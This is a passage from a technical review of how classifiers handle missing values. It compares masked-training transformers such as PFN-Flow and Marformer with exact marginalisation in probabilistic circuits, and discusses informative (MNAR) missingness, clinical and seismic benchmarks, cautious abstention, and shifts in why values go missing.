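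The first group provides little evidence about handling missing values, because 18 of its 33 tables are missing less than 1% of their values, and one is missing a single value out of more than a thousand. PFN-Flow probably leads there because it classifies well in general. The second group, with 11% to 48% of values missing, is more informative, but it is small and includes two versions of a horse-colic table and two of a liver-disease table.

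The second row of the results is a better test of the simulated masks, because its model differs from PFN-Flow only in that one simulated gap can't cause another. Simulating linked gaps added 0.003 to the AUC in the first group and 0.011 in the second. This is expected if the benefit comes from handling gaps, but with ten tables it could also be chance. Liang and colleagues don't report results for the same transformer pretrained on complete tables, which would show how much training on gaps contributes overall.

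PFN-Flow takes 0.06 seconds for a table of 1,000 cases and 50 features, compared with 161 seconds for CatBoost with TDM and 4.7 seconds for XGBoost without imputation. PFN-Flow's time excludes 120 hours of pretraining on one graphics processor, which is as long as running CatBoost with TDM on about 2,700 such tables, or XGBoost on more than 90,000. Users don't have to repeat the pretraining.

The simulation deletes values from labelled and test cases by the same rule, so PFN-Flow would almost never have been trained on a table with complete labelled cases and large gaps in the test cases. Its results therefore can't be applied to settings where values are deleted only at test time.

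### Marformer and exact inference

Marformer predicts a probability distribution for every missing variable at once. Classification is the special case in which the class is one of the missing variables. The model is a transformer with one vector per variable, which records the variable's identity, whether it is missing, and a current estimate of its distribution. For a missing variable, the estimate starts uniform, and each layer refines it using the vectors of the other variables. Training hides 15% of the observed values at random, and the model learns to predict them from the rest.

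This recipe works on training data that already have gaps, but Singh and colleagues can justify it only if those gaps are MCAR. They describe a case with two binary variables that agree 80% of the time. The first is always observed, and the second is observed much more often when the first is 1. Suppose these rates are 90% and 10%, and both values of each variable are equally common. When the second variable is 0, the first is also 0 in 80% of all cases. Among the cases where the second was observed, however, the share is

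0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 31%.

Marformer would learn 31%, although these values are missing at random (MAR). Singh and colleagues plan to correct this in later work by filling in missing training values with Marformer's predictions before masking.

Their first experiment compares Marformer with exact inference in Bayesian networks, a kind of probabilistic graphical model. They generated ten random networks of ten binary variables and hid each value with probability one half, in both the training and the test cases. The training sets ranged from 10 to 2,000 cases. They gave the competing joint model, but not Marformer, information about which variables depended on which, the form of the dependence, and the distribution from which the true parameters were drawn. The joint model only had to estimate the parameters before computing its predictions exactly.

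Singh and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each method's predictions were from the true probabilities. They trained Marformers with two, four and six layers. The two larger ones came closer to the true probabilities than the joint model did, and the smallest did worse. With only ten training cases, neither approach was clearly better, and a few of Marformer's predictions were badly wrong.

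The joint model did worse because its parameters were poor. Its fitting algorithm can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even when better ones exist. Starting from ten random points and keeping the best result helped but didn't solve the problem. Ten variables have 1,024 equally likely masks, and 2,000 training cases contain about 86% of them even before any extra hiding, so the experiment doesn't test performance on unfamiliar masks.

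In the second experiment, the ten variables were correlated Gaussians, each cut into five levels, again with half the values missing. The joint model did better than Marformer with little training data but worse with more. It did much better when fitting started from the true parameters, so optimisation was again the obstacle.

The third experiment avoided that obstacle. It simulated judges rating items on a scale from 1 to 4, with most ratings missing. The joint model had the correct form and averaged its predictions over many plausible sets of parameters instead of choosing one. With 4,000 items, it reached a log-loss (cross-entropy on the hidden ratings) of 0.600, against 0.683 for Marformer. A well-fitted joint model still predicted better, but it took about 757 minutes, compared with an estimated 61 for Marformer.

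Nobody knows the correct form for real data. Singh and colleagues used 225 conversations between people and an AI system. Up to three human judges, from a pool of 24, had rated each conversation on nine criteria. For the test conversations, the models received only a language model's ratings as input and had to predict the human ratings.

| Method | Log-loss, 10 training conversations | Log-loss, 175 training conversations |
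|---|---|---|
| Marformer | 1.95 | 1.007 |
| Joint model | 1.39 | 1.093 |
| Past rating frequencies | 1.38 | 1.112 |

Giving each of the four ratings a probability of 25% would score 1.39. With ten conversations, the joint model did no better than that, and Marformer did much worse because it gave high probabilities to the wrong ratings. With 175 conversations, Marformer was the best of the three.

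### Deciding whether to collect a missing value

A model that can predict from any partial input can also estimate whether a missing input is worth obtaining. For the feverish patient, it predicts a 30% chance that the blood test would come back high, which would raise the probability of infection from 41% to 90%, and a 70% chance that it would come back low, which would lower that probability to 20%. Whether the test is worth its cost depends on whether either result would change the treatment.

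Singh and colleagues use the value of information for this, which is the expected reduction in loss from choosing an action after seeing the new value instead of before. Suppose, as earlier, that an unnecessary treatment has a loss of 1 and an untreated infection has a loss of 5, so treatment is the better choice when the probability of infection is above one in six. The hospital would treat this patient now, and also after either test result, so the value of the test is zero even though the result would change the prediction a lot.

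If an untreated infection costs only 2, the threshold rises to one in three. The hospital would still treat the patient now, but not after a low result. In that case treating costs 0.8 on average and not treating costs 0.4, so the test is worth

0.7 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.28.

The hospital should order the test if it costs less than that. Marformer supplies the probabilities for this calculation in three passes, one for the current input and one for each of the test's two possible results. A probabilistic circuit could do the same.

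The estimate is accurate only if those probabilities are. If the model wrongly gave a high marker a 1% chance, the test's estimated value would be about 0.02, and the hospital would probably skip it. The calculation also considers only one value at a time. When the class depends on whether two features agree, as in the circuit worked by hand earlier, each feature may seem uninformative on its own even though the two together determine the class. Singh and colleagues have not yet tested Marformer at choosing which values to collect, but they plan to train a policy that can look further ahead.

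### Missing values in current tabular models

The first TabPFN worked on clean numerical tables of up to about 1,000 rows, and version 2 added support for missing values. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the current version, which learned from simulated tables and accepts up to a million rows. TabPFN-3 joins a missingness indicator to each cell's value before the first layer, so users don't need to impute missing values.

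Prior Labs' main benchmarks vary the number of rows, features and classes, but none varies the missing rate, so they don't show how well the model predicts when many values are missing. The results for PFN-Flow don't isolate the effect of missing values either, because its two groups contain different tables. The fall in its AUC from 0.869 to 0.817 may only mean that the second group's tables are harder.

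The closest evidence comes from TabFSBench, which removes whole columns at test time. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) lowers TabPFN version 2's robustness score from 10 to 9 because of its TabFSBench results. It makes no such deduction for version 2.5, but cautions that independent researchers have had little time to examine that model.

### Comparison with exact marginalisation

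Masked training works with any architecture, which is an advantage on complete inputs. In Prior Labs' tests on 51 tables, TabPFN-3 beat tuned boosted trees in at least 80% of comparisons. Circuits have usually done no better than ordinary networks. Training on masks can reduce accuracy somewhat, since one network has to learn a different prediction rule for every set of observed features. That may be why the smallest Marformer did worse than the joint model while the larger ones did better.

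Circuits and neural networks both classify a partial input in a single pass, though the computation in Marformer's pass grows with the square of the number of variables. They differ more in training, where a network needs many masked copies of each case or long pretraining on simulated tables, while a circuit needs no examples with missing values.

A circuit also guarantees that its answers for different masks are consistent, because they all come from one distribution, though that distribution can be wrong. A network that outputs 90% for a high marker and 20% for a low one might output 15% when the marker is missing, even though any weighted average of the two results must lie between 20% and 90%. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that nothing forces Marformer's predictions to fit a single joint distribution, and that neither Marformer nor any fast approximate method can guarantee accurate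 answers for every Bayesian network.

The main risk of masked training is that the gaps in use will differ from those in training. The LeNet trained with 25% of pixels missing misclassified most digits when 90% were missing. When the training data are complete, the remedy is to train on every kind of gap that might occur in use, including whole blocks of missing features. A circuit does not need these gaps to be anticipated during training.

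If the training data never show two features together, neither a neural network nor a circuit can learn how they are related, and the circuit's answer depends on the assumptions in its structure. For such cases, Singh and colleagues suggest rewarding a network for uncertain predictions on inputs unlike its training data, or averaging the predictions of several networks, which may disagree. They have not yet tested either idea.

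## Values that are missing for a reason

Most of the experiments so far deleted values at random. In real records, a value is often missing for a reason related to the value itself or to the class, and its absence is then evidence that a classifier can use.

### How marginalisation fails

At one clinic, 30% of patients have a certain disease. A test for it reads high in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Staff often don't bother to enter a normal result, so the record lacks 80% of low readings but only 20% of high ones. Among 1,000 patients, the records look like this:

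| | High, recorded | Low, recorded | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick (300) | 216 | 6 | 78 |
| Healthy (700) | 56 | 126 | 518 |

For a new patient with no result, marginalisation sums over the two possible readings and leaves the probability of disease unchanged at 30%. But only 78 of the 596 patients without a result (13%) are sick. A doctor who treats anyone with a probability above one in six would treat this patient at 30% but not at 13%.

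Marginalisation goes wrong here because it uses the wrong weights. The disease has a probability of 79.4% after a high reading and 4.5% after a low one, and marginalisation averages the two using the overall share of high readings, 34%. Among the missing readings, only 68 of 596, or 11.4%, are high. With that weight, the average is

0.114 × 0.794 + 0.886 × 0.045 = 0.13.

Imputation can distort the prediction even more. Two thirds of all readings are low, but most of the recorded ones are high, so filling in the most common recorded value (high) gives the new patient an estimated 79% chance of disease.

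MNAR gaps can also distort a joint model during training. A model fitted to the recorded readings would estimate that the test reads high in 97% of the sick (216 of 222) and 31% of the healthy (56 of 182). It would then give a patient with a high reading a 58% chance of disease instead of 79%, even though that patient's data are complete.

Catoire and colleagues call the 30% in this example the "missingness-unconditional" probability and the 13% the "missingness-conditional" one. They point out that maximum likelihood and multiple imputation are meant to estimate the first, which may be impossible under MNAR. A classifier that learns from the observed values and the mask is trained to estimate the second. The mask can matter for complete cases too. In their brain-injury example, a patient who can name her medicines is less likely to have a severe injury, whatever the medicines are.

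Real records contain evidence of this kind. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, cites Denis Agniel and colleagues' study of common laboratory tests. For many of these tests, the time a doctor requested the test predicted death within three years better than the result did.

### Benchmarks on incomplete health records

*Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) tested how much classifiers gain from the evidence that missing values provide. It used four databases that already had missing values: records from French trauma centres, the UK Biobank cohort, the MIMIC-III intensive-care records and an American health survey. Ten of the 13 tasks were classification, such as predicting death, shock or cancer. The training and test data had the same natural gaps, and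 the data sets ranged from 2,500 to 100,000 cases.

Every method used gradient-boosted trees. Some imputed missing values first, with or without missingness indicators. Another, "missing incorporated in attributes" (MIA), needs no imputation. Like XGBoost, it learns which branch missing values should follow at each split, and it can also split cases by whether the feature is missing. The table gives each imputer's average rank among the 12 methods, where lower is better.

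| Imputation | Without indicators | With indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Median | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Iterative regression | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 11.5 | 8.9 |

MIA ranked 4.3, ahead of all of these. Adding missingness indicators improved every imputer, and mean imputation did better than the more elaborate methods with or without them.

The differences in accuracy behind these ranks were small. Indicators helped noticeably in predicting haemorrhagic shock in intensive care from 2,500 cases, where the average AUC was 0.77 and they added about 0.015 after mean imputation and 0.02 after iterative regression. They added less than 0.001 in predicting death among trauma patients, where the average AUC was already 0.97. MIA's lead over mean imputation with indicators was usually a few thousandths. With 2,500 cases, this lead was significant at the 5% level, but not after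 correction for the number of comparisons. With more cases, it was not significant at all.

Only bagging did clearly better. It trains 100 copies of a pipeline on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions. Bagging with iterative regression and indicators, which resembles multiple imputation, had the best average rank, 2.6. Bagging worked equally well with mean imputation and indicators, which suggests that the benefit comes from combining many predictors rather than from averaging over plausible missing values. For each task with 100,000 cases, bagging took 369 days of processor time, compared with 1.9 days for MIA.

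On average, a feature had a correlation above 0.3 with only 12% of the others, so the observed values may have given elaborate imputers little information about the missing ones.

This agrees with the 2024 benchmark of automated machine learning by George Paterakis and colleagues, in which no method did significantly better than simple imputation with indicators. According to Le Morvan and Varoquaux, that held for both natural and simulated missing values. On data with natural missing values, adding indicators brought a small but significant improvement for most imputers. Simple imputation with indicators also needed the least computation, and Paterakis and colleagues recommend it as the default.

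### What natural gaps cannot show

When values are naturally missing from a dataset, nobody knows what they were. Perez-Lebel and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not check how accurate their imputations were. They also could not measure how accurate the same classifiers would have been on complete inputs, so their results show which method loses the least accuracy but not how much any method loses.

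The missingness mechanism is also unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues took the benefit of missingness indicators as a sign that the missingness was informative. That is plausible for health records, but Le Morvan and Varoquaux later found that indicators also help when values are missing completely at random, so the benefit alone doesn't prove that the missingness was informative.

More data of the same kind would not settle the question. The clinic's table, for example, has a second explanation. The test may read high in 97% of the sick and 31% of the healthy, and staff may omit results according to how ill the patient looks, regardless of the reading, losing 26% of results from the sick and 74% from the healthy. This would produce the same six numbers. The first explanation makes the gaps MNAR, while the second makes them MAR, because the training records include each patient's diagnosis.

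For new patients at the same clinic, both explanations give a 13% probability of disease without a result and 79% with a high one, and a classifier that uses the mask can learn both figures from the table. If the clinic began to record every result, a high reading would still mean a 79% chance of disease under the first explanation, but only 58% under the second.

### Adding the mask to a joint model

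A joint model can treat the mask as one more thing to explain. Villanueva and Mauá (2022), in *Tractable Classification with Non-Ignorable Missing Data Using Generative Random Forests*, do this in a probabilistic circuit by attaching to each possible value of a feature the probability that the value goes unrecorded. Under ordinary marginalisation, every leaf of a missing feature outputs 1. In their circuit, the leaf for a high reading would output 0.2 and the leaf for a low one 0.8. The circuit still needs only one pass, which gives

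- sick: 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.078
- healthy: 0.7 × (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.518

and therefore a 13% probability of disease. If both leaves had the same output, it would cancel out and the answer would return to 30%.

This construction assumes that whether a feature is missing depends only on its own value. It also requires the recording rates, which can't be estimated from the incomplete records alone but can be estimated with a smaller sample that has no gaps, or has MAR gaps. If 34% of patients in such a sample have a high reading and the clinic's records show one for 27.2%, the clinic records 27.2 / 34 = 80% of high readings.

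In some fields, scientific knowledge helps supply the rates. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) studies the seismic network that monitors compliance with the nuclear test-ban treaty. Software combines signals from up to 45 stations into candidate events, and experts reject more than half of these as false. The software uses only the stations that detected something, while the experts also consider whether the other stations should have detected the event if it were real.

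Cohen and colleagues use an event's estimated location, depth and magnitude to calculate the probability π that each active station would detect it. A station that detects the event adds log π to the event's score, and one that doesn't adds log(1 − π). A missed detection therefore lowers the score by only 0.1 if π was 0.10, but by 3.0 if π was 0.95. Separate scores measure how well the arrival times and signal strengths fit the event. Stations that were switched off are left out, because their failure to detect the event has nothing to do with the event itself.

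They trained on events from before November 2022 and tested on 61,658 events from the following year. The last column gives the share of false events that each classifier rejected while keeping 95% of the real ones.

| Classifier and inputs | AUC | False events rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, basic features | 0.865 | 30% |
| … plus fit of the recorded signals | 0.876 | 35% |
| … plus detection and silence scores | 0.925 | 59% |
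| Random forest, station activity and detections only | 0.931 | 64% |
| Random forest, with all the features above as well | 0.948 | 72% |

The basic features already include the number of detecting stations, so the large gain in the third row must come from which stations were silent. The first random forest was given only which stations were active and which detected the event, without any measurements, and it still beat the logistic regression that used every score. However, the experts who labelled the events also look at silent stations. The results therefore measure how well a classifier reproduces the experts' judgements, and they probably overstate how much silent stations reveal about whether an event was real.

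In a simulation with invented sensors, logistic regression on these scores also beat a random forest on the raw data, especially with only 100 training cases. But in the simulation, the scores were based on an almost perfect model of real events, including the exact rule for how sensors detect them.

### Abstaining when the reason is unknown

Hospitals seldom have a physical theory that explains why values are missing from their records. A more cautious approach is to check whether the predicted class depends on why the values are missing, and to abstain if it does.

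*Cautious Classification with Data Missing Not at Random using Generative Random Forests* (2021) checks whether the classifier would predict the same class for every possible completion of the missing values. If so, it would also predict that class under every missingness mechanism that depends only on the features, because such a mechanism can only change the weight of each completion. For a tree converted into a circuit, the check takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. If the predicted class depends on the completion, the classifier returns all the classes that remain possible.

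This rule often abstains when there is a good answer. At the clinic, a high reading would make disease more likely than health and a low reading would do the opposite, so the rule would never classify a patient whose reading is missing.

Villanueva and Mauá therefore let an expert supply a range for each recording rate. Suppose staff are sure that between 10% and 30% of high readings and between 70% and 90% of low ones go missing. The probability of disease for a patient without a result then lies between 9% and 18%, so "healthy" is the more probable class throughout the range. Villanueva and Mauá also derive ranges from incomplete records alone, but these can be too wide to help. The clinic's records show only that staff enter at least 31% of high readings and at least 18% of low ones, so every missing reading could have been high.

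They trained generative random forests on complete data and tested both rules on cases with simulated MNAR gaps. The table compares the rules with a forest that marginalises and always returns a class.

| Data set | Average missing | Marginalising: accuracy | All completions: answered | Accuracy when answered | Ranges: answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA (2 classes) | 24.5 of 180 | 79.1% | 69.1% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 83.0% |
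| Jester (5 classes) | 3.6 of 10 | 36.4% | 2.7% | 41.5% | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Insurance (3 classes) | 1.3 of 27 | 78.2% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 95.7% | 84.3% |
| NLTCS (2 classes) | 1.1 of 16 | 93.9% | 85.7% | 97.7% | 96.4% | 94.9% |

On the DNA data, the stricter rule abstained on 31% of cases. The marginalising forest must have been right on only about 57% of these, little better than a coin toss, so the rule did find cases where the forest was unreliable. On Jester, the rule abstained on almost every case. With ranges, the classifier answered far more often but was less accurate on three of the four data sets.

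The figures for the fourth, Insurance, appear to contain an error. If the classifier returned a single class in 95.7% of cases and was right in 84.3% of those, the set it returned must have included the true class in at least 80.7% of all cases, but Villanueva and Mauá report 79.9%. Their other figures imply an accuracy of about 79.5% when it returned a single class.

Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. Villanueva and Mauá also use a score that gives half a point for a set of two classes containing the right one, a third for a set of three, and so on. On this score, the version with ranges did better than the marginalising forest on DNA (80.2 against 79.1) and worse on the other three data sets. The stricter rule did worse on all four. A forest that abstained whenever its top two classes were close would also be more accurate on the remaining cases, but Villanueva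 and Mauá report no comparison with one.

### When the reasons change

The main objection to using the mask is that values go missing for reasons specific to a place and time. If the clinic installed software that recorded every reading, results would go missing only when a sample was lost. A patient without a result would then have a 30% chance of disease, but a classifier trained on the old records would still output 13%. Marginalisation with the true test rates, which was wrong under the old system, would give the correct probability.

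Groenwold argues that a classifier can itself cause such a change. If a family doctor doesn't measure a patient's cholesterol, it is often because the patient seems at low risk, so a missing measurement is a good sign. Once doctors learn that a risk model uses cholesterol, they may measure it in more patients, and a missing measurement then no longer means the same thing.

He simulated 20,000 patients with one recorded predictor and one that nobody records. About half the values of the recorded predictor were missing, mostly in patients with low values of both predictors. He then applied the fitted models to 20,000 new patients. The table gives the AUC.

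| Gaps in the new patients | Mean imputation with an indicator | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism as in training | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| No gaps | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Half the values missing at random | 0.541 | 0.663 |

A model trained and tested on complete data scored 0.663. The indicator model scored higher with half its values missing, because a gap also carried information about the unrecorded predictor. When the gaps became random, the indicator made the predictions worse, because the model still gave every patient without a value a risk of about 20%, although their true average was now 34%.

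The figures for multiple imputation are too favourable because Groenwold used the outcome to impute the predictor in new patients as well as in the training data, and a doctor making a prediction doesn't know the outcome. With half the values of the only predictor missing at random, even an optimal model could reach an AUC of only about 0.60. The indicator model's avoidable loss is therefore about 0.06, not 0.12.

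The usual reply is that this matters only if the reasons for the gaps change. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of methods for clinical risk prediction, warns that models with indicators may not transfer to hospitals with different measurement protocols, but considers this no concern where the setting stays the same. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also warn that using the mask may be fragile, but add that the presence of some tests, such as a colonoscopy, is often informative in itself. The seismic classifiers worked well on a year of events that came after their training data, although a network of instruments is probably more stable than doctors' habits.

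How people use a classifier also affects the risk. Groenwold suggests that doctors are less likely to change what they measure if software flags high-risk patients automatically than if they fill in a score chart that lists the predictors. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* calls for constant monitoring and revision of models with indicators. It also warns that, even when nothing changes, a model that relies on the ordering of a specialised test may only reflect doctors' existing suspicions if they order the test only when they already suspect a disease.

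Testing a model on more records from the same hospital won't show how sensitive it is to such changes, because values are missing from those records for the same reasons. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025), a simulation study of clinical prediction models, therefore lets the missingness mechanism differ between development, validation and deployment.

If its model of the features is right, a joint model with a separate component for the mask is easier to correct when the pattern of missing values changes. When the clinic's new software arrives, someone can replace the 20% and 80% rates of missingness with a single rate for all readings, and the output for a patient without a result returns to 30%. A network trained on the mask has no such component, so it must be retrained on new records, or on old ones whose gaps have been made to match the new pattern.
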